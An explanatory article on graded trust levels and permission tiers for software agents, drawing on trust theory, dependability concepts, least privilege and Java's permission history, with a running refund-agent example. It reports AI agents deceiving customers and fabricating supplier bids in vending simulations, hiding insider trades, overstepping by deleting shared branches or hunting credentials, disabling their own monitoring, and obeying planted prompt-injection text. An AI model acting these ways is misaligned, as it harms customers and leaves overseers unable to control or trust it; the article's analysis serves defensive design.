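# Graded trust levels for software agents, and how trust relates to integrity and reliability

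## Software agents, platforms and the meanings of trust

A software agent is a computer program that works towards a goal for a person or an organisation without step-by-step direction. Agents search databases, answer customers, write software and spend money. An agent's operator has to decide which files it may open, whether it may send messages or make payments, and which of its actions a human should review first. One way to do this is graded trust, in which the operator assigns each agent a level, allows more actions at higher levels, and promotes or demotes the agent as evidence about it accumulates.

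Most of the vocabulary predates language models. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described a software agent as a program that can exercise the authority of a person or organisation, pursue a goal on its own and interact with other agents it meets. In the report's model, an agent consists of code and state, which is the data the program has stored so far. It runs on a platform, the system that executes it and controls its access to files, tools, networks and money. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent normally runs with its principal's permissions, so its mistaken actions also carry the principal's authority.

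Suppose an online shop hands its refund requests to an agent. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Each refund it handles correctly without a human saves the shop $2, and each wrong one costs $200. The shop is the principal, even though customers, who are not principals, write most of what the agent reads.

A shop can inspect its own agent, but nobody can inspect every agent in an open multi-agent system. In *Developing an Integrated Trust and Reputation Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt define such a system as one whose agents can join and leave at any time and belong to different owners with different aims. They infer that the agents will probably be unreliable and self-interested, that no agent can know everything about its surroundings, and that no central authority can control all the agents.

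### From travelling programs to language models

In the 1990s, the agents that worried security researchers were mobile agents, programs that could pause mid-run on one machine, move across a network with their stored state, and resume on another. They were attractive partly because they could be more efficient. Farmer, Guttman and Swarup pointed out in *Security for Mobile Agents* that someone searching a very large text database may do better to send the program to the data than to bring the data to the program.

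Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, trace the history of the idea that agents could cooperate across the internet. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body dating from 1996, specified how agents should communicate, including the preconditions and intended effects of each message. The specifications never caught on across the open web, which had settled on simple requests that are each handled independently of earlier ones. Even agents that followed the standard needed side agreements before they could work together. A second wave of work, in the 2000s, tried to label the web's data so that agents could reason over it, but failed largely because of the effort labelling required. Petrova and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck was the agents themselves, which lacked the general reasoning ability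 that would have made this standardisation worthwhile.

Large language models removed much of that bottleneck. An agent today is typically a language model running in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the record of what has happened so far, picks an action such as a search or a payment, receives the result, and picks again. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (November 2024) standardizes how agents connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (April 2025) standardizes how they communicate with each other. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), agents now manage company files, carry out financial transactions, and write and deploy code.

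Whereas a mobile agent carried its code to an unfamiliar machine, a language-model agent mostly stays where its operator put it and receives unfamiliar text through emails, web pages and tool output.

### Four directions of attack

NIST withdrew the 1999 report in 2018, saying that technology had become far more complex than the environment the report covered. The report's method of sorting threats by who attacks whom still works.

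An agent can attack its platform by posing as another agent to reach services it has no right to use, reading or changing data without permission, or using so much computing power that the platform stalls. Jansen and Karygiannis note that a programming error can also cause a stall, without any malice. For example, a refund agent might get stuck in a loop and stall the platform by looking up the same order ten thousand times.

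Agents can also attack each other. One might pose as a well-known vendor and trick a buyer's agent into revealing card numbers, flood a competitor with messages, or complete a deal and later deny it. The worst attack is rewriting another agent's code, because the victim keeps its reputation while its behaviour changes.

A platform can attack the agents it runs. It can observe each instruction an agent executes and read any data the agent has not encrypted. It can also hold back an agent's order to a stock market, or change a "sell" message to "buy". The agent cannot prevent these attacks, though it can sometimes detect them.

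Finally, people, remote programs and agents on other machines can attack the platform from outside. Besides ordinary break-ins, Jansen and Karygiannis describe an attacker who intercepts an agent's purchase order and replays it several times, so that the agent buys more than intended.

Language models blur the scheme's categories a little. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, a customer's email to the shop might contain a hidden line telling the agent to pay out $500, and the agent might obey. The attack starts with an outsider and ends with the agent misusing its platform, so an operator who defends against only one of these is only partly protected.

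### Why all-or-nothing trust fails

The two simplest policies are to let an agent do everything its user can do, and to let it do nothing except read.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-0 by Default* that today's coding agents start with full access. (Ring 0 is the processor mode that operating systems reserve for their own core.) The model's output runs with the user's full authority, whether it responds to the user's request, a tool's result or an extension from the internet. Approval prompts and sandboxes, which are enforced boundaries around a running program, limit this authority at the agent's edge but create no lower level of privilege inside it. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to agent builders treating the model as a cooperative component, whereas operating system builders assumed that any running program might be hostile.

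Full access exposes a platform to every error the agent makes. If a share *p* of the refund agent's refunds is wrong, the shop gains on average 2(1 − *p*) − 200*p* dollars per refund, or 2 − 202*p*. The gain falls to zero at *p* = 2/202, a little under 1%. An agent that gets 98% of refunds right loses the shop $2,040 per thousand refunds, because the 980 correct ones save $1,960 and the 20 wrong ones cost $4,000. At 99.5% right, the shop gains $990 per thousand. These figures cover only wrong refunds. An agent with full access could also delete the order records or email the entire customer list, and the cost of those errors is harder to estimate.

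Read-only access avoids these losses but also gives up the $2 gain, because a member of staff has to issue each refund. The agent can still look up orders and summarise complaints. This access can also do harm, because order histories are private.

Neither policy distinguishes between actions that could do little harm and actions that could do a lot. In 1999, Jansen and Karygiannis described a graded alternative, in which an agent faces stricter identity checks when more is at stake. In their example, an agent that only looks at publicly advertised prices may not have to identify itself, but it must prove its identity before it can complete a purchase.

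### Trust, trustworthiness and reliability

An operator needs more than proof of identity to trust an agent. Jansen and Karygiannis observed that an authenticated agent can comply with every security policy on a platform and still lie to the other agents there. Trust therefore needs a definition that an operator can apply.

In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, tried to set out a minimum consensus on such terms across several engineering specialities. They define trust as "accepted dependence". System A depends on system B to the extent that B's failures damage A's own service, and A trusts B when A, or someone on A's behalf, judges that amount of dependence acceptable. The judgment may be written into a contract, or it may be unthinking, or even unwilling if A has no alternative. The fewer provisions A makes for B's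 failures, the more A trusts B, so trust can be seen in a system's design. By this definition, a shop that pays whatever its agent approves trusts the agent completely, even if the manager is nervous about it.

Other definitions put trust in the mind of the one who trusts. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, calls it a feeling of certainty, sometimes on inconclusive evidence, that a system will not fail or will meet its specification. For Huynh and colleagues it is a subjective probability that another agent will perform a particular action. What trust really consists of is a dispute of its own, but accepted dependence has a practical advantage here, because an operator can set it. A trust level is then the grade a platform gives an agent, which fixes how much dependence the platform accepts. (Older security writing attaches the phrase to whole computer systems. The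 US government's "Orange Book" criteria graded those from D, minimal protection, to A1, verified design.)

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that would justify trust. An agent can have either without the other. Shirey counts a system as trustworthy only if people trust it and it also warrants that trust, because someone can validate its behaviour convincingly, for instance by formal analysis or code review. Avižienis and colleagues treat trustworthiness as essentially equivalent to dependability. Their test is that a dependable system avoids service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. All systems fail sometimes, so the test depends on what counts as acceptable. The refund agent's figures put the limit at one wrong refund for every hundred right ones, which is what the shop can afford on average.

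Reliability is a narrower concept, which Avižienis and colleagues define as continuity of correct service. They list it as one attribute of dependability, alongside availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. A reliable agent performs correctly over repeated runs and under changing conditions. Competence, the ability to do the task correctly at all, is a weaker property that one good demonstration may be enough to establish, whereas establishing reliability requires a record of performance.

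### Three senses of integrity

Code integrity means that nobody has improperly altered an agent's program or its stored state. This is close to the engineering definition in Avižienis and colleagues, the absence of improper alterations to a system. They count as improper any unauthorised change, where there is a policy on authorisation, as well as damage and any action that blocks a correct update. If someone stops the refund agent from receiving this year's refund rules, the agent has lost integrity in their sense, even though none of its files have changed.

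Data integrity usually means that nobody has changed a piece of information without permission. Agents need a stricter standard, under which the information must also come from a source entitled to influence the agent's action. A customer's unaltered email meets this standard when the customer is reporting that a kettle arrived broken, but not when the customer is telling the agent what the refund limit is.

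The third sense of integrity comes from the study of trust between people, where it means adhering to principles that the trusting party accepts. Integrity of character concerns what an agent is disposed to aim at, and checking the agent's files cannot establish it.

Reliability tends to get mixed in with related concepts such as integrity. An older US definition of system integrity included the "logical correctness and reliability of the operating system", and Shirey tells authors not to use it because it mixes several concepts in a potentially misleading way. Mixing these properties would cause serious problems for agents, since each can fail while the others hold.

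An agent can be reliable and still do harm after someone has tampered with it. Farmer and colleagues imagine a mobile agent that visits two competing airlines to book a cheap flight. The first airline's server finds that its rival is cheaper and changes the number of seats in the agent's stored state from two to 100. The agent then books 100 seats with the rival without error. The rival's flight now appears full, so later passengers have to fly with the first airline. More testing of the agent's booking skills would not have revealed anything wrong.

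An agent can also be intact but incompetent, so it can fail without an attacker. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes an earlier trial in which a language model, put in charge of sales, offered to see customers face to face, dressed in a blazer and tie. It also promised refunds it never processed.

In the later test that TechRadar reported, which was a simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 was plainly competent. It ended the simulated year with $8,017, against $5,478 and $3,591 for its two rivals. It also withheld refunds. According to the website Claude World, the model promised $3.50 to a customer who complained about an expired chocolate bar, then never sent it, reasoning that "every dollar counts". A log of unpaid refunds would look much the same for both agents, although greater ability would have helped the first agent's customers, while the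 second agent's ability was working against its customers.

Opus 4.6's instruction to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance can only partly explain its deception. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, the company behind the test, reports no such deception by the later model, though it still joined some price cartels and had weaker business results. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating bids from suppliers. These are simulations, and a model may behave differently with a real shop. Still, a platform that set trust levels by earnings alone would have given Opus 5 a higher level than Opus 4.8.

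## Trusting an agent's competence and trusting its intentions

The vending-machine tests measured how much money each model could make. Before giving an agent more access, a platform's operators also need to know how it will use that ability. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council, built a theory of trust around these two judgments, intended for software agents as well as people.

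### Ability, willingness and the decision to delegate

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that trust always concerns a particular action that serves a particular goal, because someone who wants nothing has no reason to trust anybody. The trusting party must also believe at least two things about the other agent: that it is able to do the task and that it will do it. If the other agent can make choices, believing that it will act means believing both that it intends to do the task and that it will persist with it.

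The shop's goal is to refund customers with valid claims and nobody else. The manager might believe the refund agent can apply the refund policy but doubt that it will when a customer pleads for an exception.

Castelfranchi and Falcone then put a number on trust:

*degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness*

The three factors, each between 0 and 1, express how certain the trusting party is that the agent will have the opportunity to act, is able to act, and will act. If the manager is 99% certain of each, their product is about 97%. If the manager reads that as the chance of a correct refund, the shop should expect to lose $4 per refund, because it breaks even at just over 99%. To break even with three equal factors, the manager would need to be about 99.7% certain of each.

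Trust comes in degrees, but the decision to delegate is yes or no. Castelfranchi and Falcone compare the degree of trust with the risk, and they add a separate limit on acceptable damage. If a possible loss exceeds that limit, the trusting party should refuse to delegate, however unlikely the loss and however large the possible gain. The shop might let its agent refund kettles but never a $20,000 catering order. A system of trust levels amounts to several of these yes-or-no decisions, one for each set of actions.

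The formula assumes that the factors are independent, which is doubtful for a language model, since a more able agent that wants to hide improper refunds will hide them better. Multiplying also throws away information. An ability of 0.99 and a willingness of 0.95 give the same product as the reverse, although Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that the two cases call for different responses. The separate factors are therefore more useful to a platform than their product.

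### Two kinds of good intention

Research on trust between people at work divides intentions further. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. From earlier studies, they identify three qualities that make a party trustworthy. Ability is skill within a specific domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting party, apart from any profit motive. Integrity here refers to character, not to untampered code or data.

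Mayer and colleagues use the example of an employee choosing a mentor to show that a manager can be competent without having good intentions toward the employee, or the reverse. If the employee confides a mistake, a capable and principled manager who feels no attachment to the employee may use the information in whatever way most helps the company. A kind manager who lacks ability may tell the wrong people and damage the employee's career.

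A refund agent that refuses valid claims to save the shop money could be benevolent towards the shop but lack integrity. Integrity in this sense depends on who is judging. Mayer and colleagues note that a party committed to profit at all costs would lack integrity unless the trusting party accepted that principle. In the vending-machine simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 had an instruction to do "whatever it takes", so its principal might have credited it with integrity when it kept a customer's $3.50, though the customer would not have. A platform that answers to both has to decide whose principles count before it can grade an agent's integrity.

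People do not reliably separate these qualities when they look at an AI system. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 US Reddit users a page with an AI assistant that displayed either one function or three. Displaying three functions made users think the assistant did more things, but had no reliable effect on how able, principled or well-meaning they thought it was. However, users who found the assistant more intelligent also tended to rate it higher on all three qualities. Although this is only a correlation, it is a reason to ask operators about each quality separately, since a single rating could reflect how clever an agent seems rather than evidence of its good intentions.

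*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) treats AI agents as potential insiders, the security term for people who abuse legitimate access. Martin and Mercer find that three criteria for trusting human staff, integrity, competence and consistency, apply reasonably well to agents, but that a fourth, "benign intentions", is less clear-cut. An agent's intention might lie in its design or its instructions, or it might emerge from neither. They also warn against assuming that every misleading act is deceitful. In one experiment, a model traded on inside information and hid its reasons from its manager. They note that its stated goal was to make money, and that its prompts suggested only that management disapproved of such trades.

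A platform can avoid much of this difficulty by defining an agent's intentions as the goals it is disposed to pursue across the situations it will meet. The platform then needs evidence about the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't have to decide whether the agent has a mind.

### Is trust only a probability?

In 1988, the sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trusting someone as believing they are likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, that we would consider cooperating with them. Huynh and colleagues' definition for software agents belongs to the same tradition. The economist Oliver Williamson concluded that if trust means only this, the word is unnecessary in discussing commerce, because it adds nothing to a calculation of risk.

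Castelfranchi and Falcone agree with Williamson's inference but reject its premise. They describe an anxious father who wants to know whether his daughter is safe with a boy from her brother's school. He asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing rather than for a percentage, and he doesn't ask about the colour of the boy's car. A bare probability cannot explain why the boy's character matters and the colour of his car doesn't. It also cannot explain why training, a promise or a contract should make a good outcome more likely, so it gives no guidance on which to try.

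A related argument is that predictability is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Everyone can predict the punishment, so nobody brings bad news. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2010), in *Trust Theory*, describe the same problem as "a very bad service but a sure one". This is a good argument against equating trust with predictability, but it doesn't apply to Gambetta's definition, which is specifically about the probability of a helpful or harmless act.

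### Two agents that fail equally often

Suppose two refund agents, A and B, each get 5% of refunds wrong. Agent A makes mistakes, while Agent B's developer built it to approve false claims from accomplices. Either agent would lose the shop $8,100 per thousand refunds, so the manager needs only the probability of a wrong refund to decide that neither should pay customers without review.

The manager's next steps should differ. Suppose A has trouble with foreign currency. Of 1,000 requests, 100 involve foreign currency, and 45 of A's 50 wrong refunds are among them. If staff take over those 100, A handles the other 900 with five wrong refunds, and the shop gains $790. The manager could then give A a better currency converter, retest A, and return the foreign-currency requests to A if it passes.

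Taking the suspicious orders away from B would achieve little, because the accomplices could submit claims on whatever orders B still handled. B's developer chose the 5% and could raise it when the shop raises B's refund limit, or keep it low while staff are watching. The $200 average cost might also rise, since the accomplices can aim for the largest payments.

The shop should therefore cut off B's access entirely, including the order lookups that A can safely keep. It should search past refunds for linked accounts and examine any other agents from the same developer. The manager can ask A why it made a mistake and use the answer to guide the investigation, but B's answer is very weak evidence without independent support.

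A defender of the probability view could reply that a single figure of 5% is too coarse. The manager should estimate separate chances of failure for foreign orders, large payments, claims from linked accounts, and work that nobody is checking. With enough of these estimates, A and B would look quite different, and trust could be explained by probabilities alone.

This reply seems right in principle, but there are endlessly many conditions to test. To know that linked accounts matter more than the day of the week, the manager needs some theory of how the agent works and who might gain from its failures. So a set of probabilities can be enough for the final decision, as Gambetta's definition implies, but Castelfranchi and Falcone are right that a platform needs a theory of the agent to find those probabilities.

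### Systematic and random errors

Repeated runs provide some evidence about why an agent fails. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

*error = bias² + variance*

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. The share of error that comes from variance is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if all its mistakes are inconsistent.

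Hägele and colleagues found that this share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern held for multiple-choice science questions and programming tasks, and when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. They tested models from 2025, which are well behind today's best.

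The split is useful in practice because averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with groups of up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. If a refund agent has an independent 5% chance of error each time it considers a request, the shop can run it three times and follow the majority. The majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time, so a loss of $8.10 per refund becomes a gain of about 54 cents, before the cost of the extra runs. If the agent is instead wrong about the same 5% of requests every time, voting doesn't reduce its errors. The shop can use voting only because it happens before any money moves. Hägele and colleagues point out that many actions are irreversible, which makes this kind of correction impractical.

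An agent can make systematic errors without intending to. If agent A always uses last year's exchange rate, its errors are as consistent as B's. The manager could tell the two apart by giving them the right rate, which should correct A's errors but not B's.

The results also do not show that wrong aims are rare. Hägele and colleagues note that bias can come from a model failing to meet its training objective, or from developers choosing an objective that differs from what they wanted. They believe their tasks involved little of the second problem, but they worry that it could become the main source of bias as models improve.

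*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) offers a different breakdown. It compares language models' scores with a measured real-world outcome and estimates how much of the variation in the error comes from the model, the wording of the prompt, the item being scored and the case itself. An operator can rewrite the prompt if that is the main source of variation, but changing the model will help much less if most of the variation comes from the cases.

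### Relying on software without trusting it

Many philosophers would object to calling any of this trust. Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust* distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. We trust people when we depend on their good will, but we can also depend on their habits, fear or self-interest. Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Similarly, after someone poisons food in the local shop, customers who no longer trust the people around them may still have to shop there and rely on security guards to deter poisoners.

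If trust requires good will and software has none, people can rely on software but cannot trust it. According to *Keep Trusting*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who worked on the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al argues that trust has a specific function that is absent between humans and AI, so even people who use Netflix's recommendations or Google Maps every day do not trust them.

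The objection extends to trust between programs. Giubilini quotes an account by Maria Rosaria Taddeo in which one artificial agent trusts another if the other's proportion of successful actions exceeds a threshold, and asks whether this is still trust. The debate was still open near the end of 2025, which Ferrario found somewhat disheartening.

One reply is that the dispute is partly about what "trust" means. Falcone (1998), in *Principles of trust for MAS*, treats reliance on objects and tools as the most basic form of trust, and builds on it to reach social forms that involve morality and reputation. In this basic sense, a platform can trust an agent the way a person trusts a ladder.

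A platform could stop using the word "trust" and still need to distinguish an agent's competence from its intentions. A ladder fails by breaking, but an agent chooses among actions, so it can also fail by working competently towards the wrong goal, as agent B does. Baier herself suggests analysing trust as entrusting, in which one party trusts another with something valued and gives them some discretion over how to look after it. This description fits a shop that gives an agent a refund budget, even if the agent has no good will to depend on.

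The objection is still a practical reason not to count an agent's friendly tone or fluent apology as evidence of good will. It also helps keep responsibility with the people who built and deployed the agent, since a shop that feels "betrayed" by its software may forget to ask what those people did.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

Baier also describes a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way because he has taken charge of more than the parents entrusted to him.

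Coding agents do much the same. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a software project). The agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The table applies these reasons to the refund agent and adds a suitable response to each.

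| Cause | What goes wrong | Refund example | Response after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | The agent pursues the user's goal beyond what the user would approve | It raises its own refund limit to settle a complaint | Spell out the limit and test whether the agent keeps to it |
| Honest mistake | The agent misjudges what its action will affect | It refunds another customer's order with a similar number | Supply the missing information and retest |
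| Prompt injection | Planted text redirects the agent | It pays $500 because of a hidden line in an email | Isolate the email and find out which other agents read it |
| Misalignment | The agent pursues a goal of its own | It withholds valid refunds to increase its balance | Withdraw access and review its earlier work |

An honest mistake is a failure of competence, while misalignment is a failure of intentions. Overeagerness doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the agent is able and wants to help but doesn't respect the limits of its authority. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, it has benevolence without enough integrity. Prompt injection begins with the agent's input, although a more competent agent would resist more of it. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misalignment in practice but was continuing to test for it.

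Anthropic concludes that "in all four cases, the defense is to block the action." The case for this is strong, because a deleted database is gone whatever the cause, and a platform with a few seconds to stop the deletion has no time to investigate. Blocking also doesn't require trusting the agent's account of itself, which is one reason Anthropic's automated check doesn't read the agent's explanations.

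But a platform can only block an action that looks wrong. Each of agent B's false refunds looks like an ordinary refund, and only the pattern of accounts reveals the fraud. Anthropic's check also let through 17% of a small set of real overeager actions. An agent that makes honest mistakes will not look for such gaps, but a hostile agent that finds one can use it repeatedly. Anthropic itself relies on diagnosis to some extent. It tuned the check to overeagerness and honest mistakes because those were the failures it had examples of, and it added a separate scan for planted instructions.

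The cause matters most once the block is in place, when the platform has to decide what the agent may do next. Lowering the agent's level for a month makes sense if it needs retraining, but little sense if it was working properly and a customer's email misled it, because a similar email could also mislead its replacement.

Sometimes nobody can establish the cause of an agent's behavior. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them, but it could not say whether "benign" over-persistence or something worse was responsible. A platform in that position can base its level of suspicion on the potential damage. It might let the agent keep looking up orders, assuming the most likely explanation is true, but stop all payments in case the worst one is.

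Castelfranchi and Falcone suggest that an investigator stop gathering evidence about an agent when more evidence would not improve the decision enough to justify the effort. A platform would reach that point almost at once for a single blocked $20 refund, but much later for an agent that has switched off its monitor, because the platform needs the monitor's records to judge everything else the agent does.

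## Permission tiers and what an agent may do at each

A platform eventually has to turn its judgment of an agent's competence and intentions into a list of things the agent may do, called a permission tier.

### Building a tier

The refund agent's operator first lists every action the agent's tools allow, including those nobody plans to use. For example, a payment tool that issues refunds may also be able to change which account receives the money.

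The operator then grades each action by the harm it could do. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) bases its severity scale on whether the system offers a way to restore the earlier state (reversibility), whether the effect reaches beyond the user's own files and records to someone else (scope), and whether the action gives another party lasting access or otherwise expands what someone can do (privilege).

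By these tests, saving a draft reply is one of the least serious things the refund agent does. Sending the reply is more serious because it reaches a customer and the agent cannot recall it. A $20 refund is also hard to undo, although its size limits the damage. The agent could quickly reverse an increase to its own refund limit, but the increase still belongs at the top of the scale because it makes every later refund more dangerous. Order lookups are hard to place on the scale because they change nothing but give a customer's address to a model that may later send email.

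Operators can't leave it to the agent to decide which actions need more permission. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on requests from parties with no authority to make them. Agents complied in 45.9% of runs when the action was reversible and in 44.8% when it moved money or sent out a credential, so they were hardly more careful when more was at stake.

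The last step is to group the actions and attach conditions. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal agent system, uses two groups. Internal tools, such as memory search, run freely, while anything outside the agent's own environment needs the user's consent each time. This is easy to understand, but it treats a delivery update and a $5,000 refund alike. Conditions such as a spending cap, a list of permitted recipients or a human sign-off can let the system treat them differently.

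A condition can also make a risky action acceptable. Suppose the shop lets the agent issue refunds only up to $50, so a wrong refund costs $50 instead of $200. By the earlier formula, the shop now breaks even at an error rate of about 3.8% instead of just under 1%. An agent that gets 98% right lost $2,040 per thousand refunds without the cap. With the cap it gains $960, almost as much as an uncapped agent that gets 99.5% right.

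The shop also needs a daily limit, because a hijacked agent could issue hundreds of $50 refunds. Even with a limit of $1,000, one day of bad refunds can cancel the savings from 500 correct ones.

### Least privilege and capabilities

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user should have only the permissions needed to complete the job. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to investigate if someone misuses a permission. For example, an airline's reservation agent may need to book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but not to print the passenger list.

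Another principle is to deny access by default and list what is allowed. If an operator forgets to list something the agent needs, the agent fails and someone soon notices. An omission from a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed, because the agent keeps working.

Language-model agents don't reliably limit themselves to the tools they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six of them chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. An operator can prevent this by removing the powerful tool, but least privilege also applies within a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends restricting the details of each call, such as the amount and recipient, and how much data the tool returns. For example, the refund agent's order lookup could return the item and price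 but not the home address.

A platform can grant narrow permissions with a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access a particular object. The main alternative is an access control list, which records who may use each object, so the platform must check who is asking. With a capability, the platform checks the ticket instead, so it can issue one for a single job without adding the agent permanently to any list.

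In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a capability specifies the agent, action, resource, session, expiry time and maximum number of calls. The platform signs it cryptographically, so changing any of these details invalidates the signature. At each call, a gateway checks that the capability is still valid and covers the requested action.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) keeps payment credentials away from the model. The model proposes a refund, and a separate program pays it only if it receives a signed token for that exact action. The token becomes void if the relevant records change before payment, for example because a staff member has already refunded the order. A model under an attacker's control can still propose a false refund, but it can't create the token needed to pay it. This protection depends on whatever issues the tokens, which may also accept a false claim.

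### Java's permission model

Web browsers once downloaded small programs called applets, written in the programming language Java, and ran them on users' computers. *Java Security Architecture*, the specification for Java's security model, describes two permission levels in the model's first version. Programs already on the computer had full access to its files, while all applets ran in a sandbox with very limited resources.

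Java 1.1 let an applet out of the sandbox if it carried a digital signature that the user's computer recognised as trusted. The applet then had the same access as a local program, which was a lot to grant on the basis of a signature. A valid signature is good evidence of code integrity, because it shows who signed the program and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the program works or that its author means well.

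Java 1.2 replaced the two levels with individual permissions. O'Reilly's *Overview of the Java 2 Security Architecture* explains that these permissions could depend on where the code came from, who had signed it and who was running it. Local programs no longer received full trust automatically. For instance, a shop could allow programs that came from its own server and carried its signature to read one folder of orders and nothing else.

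Java's permission system followed least privilege in principle, but few developers used it. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal to retire the component that enforced these permissions, describes a developer who only wanted to restrict which files a program could read. The developer also had to identify and grant every other permission the program needed, because Java refused anything unlisted. Granting "AllPermission" was often easier. Mullan and Buckley (2024), in *JEP 486*, report that only a tiny number of applications enabled the system, and that most of those granted everything. Java 24 disabled it permanently, and Mullan and Buckley recommend isolating whole programs from the outside instead.

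The same could happen with agents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that detailed permission controls are still uncommon in agent products, and warns that users tend to grant too much access. The refund agent should be easier to restrict than a Java program because it needs only a handful of tools, whereas over 1,000 Java methods had to check permissions. A general-purpose assistant with hundreds of tools is closer to the Java case, and its owner will be tempted to allow everything.

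### What a tier can attach to

The simplest option is to give the whole agent one tier, but the agent then holds every permission it might ever need, whatever it is doing. A single tier also treats all its work as equally reliable, so it doesn't suit agent A, which was weak mainly at foreign-currency refunds.

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a separate permission level for each of an agent's skills. At "shadow" level, the agent drafts an action but does not carry it out. At "assist", a human approves each draft. At "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts and a human checks a sample, and at "full" it acts freely, subject to later audits. One sales agent could assess new leads at full level while only drafting contract negotiations. Refunds above a threshold would still need approval, however well the agent performed elsewhere. Ordinary code outside the model checks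 the level before each action, and only a human can raise the level. Larsen and Moghaddam have not tested the design, and they note that it controls what agents do but not what they read.

Per-skill levels suit agent A because competence varies from skill to skill. But a fraudulent agent like B is suspect in every task once it cheats at one, so the platform also needs a limit on the whole agent that it can lower at once.

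The word "skill" can also mean a package of instructions or code that an agent loads, often written by a stranger. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a marketplace where security researchers found 1,184 malicious packages within weeks of its launch. They propose four tiers for such skills:

- **Metadata only:** the agent sees the skill's name and description.
- **Instruction access:** the agent reads the skill's instructions.
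- **Supervised execution:** the skill can act, but only in a restricted sandbox or with approval for each action.
- **Autonomous execution:** the skill acts without individual approvals, within preset limits.

Untrusted skills start at the metadata-only tier, and the platform, not the skill's own description, determines when they move up. These tiers can be used alongside Larsen and Moghaddam's levels. For example, an agent allowed to issue refunds without approval could still be limited to seeing the name and description of a currency converter it just found online.

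A tier can also last for just one task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to match permissions to the current task rather than to an agent's lasting identity. The narrowest option is a separate permission for each action, as with the signed refund tokens. This leaves the agent with almost no unused authority, but the platform has to approve or refuse every call.

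### An experiment with task-based permissions

Setting human employees' permissions for each task was impractical because someone would have had to do it by hand. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested whether software could set permissions by reading a description of the task.

The test used 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task's label listed the minimum permissions it needed, out of 15. Noyan gave each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31 points. A small language model trained on 500 of the tasks then predicted the permissions for the other 100.

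Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure. Adding the task-based predictions raised this to 84.4%, but 23% of tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. The exposure measure counts withholding a needed permission as an improvement, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. No version met both requirements Noyan had set in advance, which were that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a needed permission and that precision (the share of granted permissions that were needed, averaged over permission types) be at least 0.90.

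The refund shop might still accept this tradeoff. If 23% of requests went back to staff, it would lose $460 in savings per thousand refunds. It would recover that if the tighter permissions prevented three wrong refunds.

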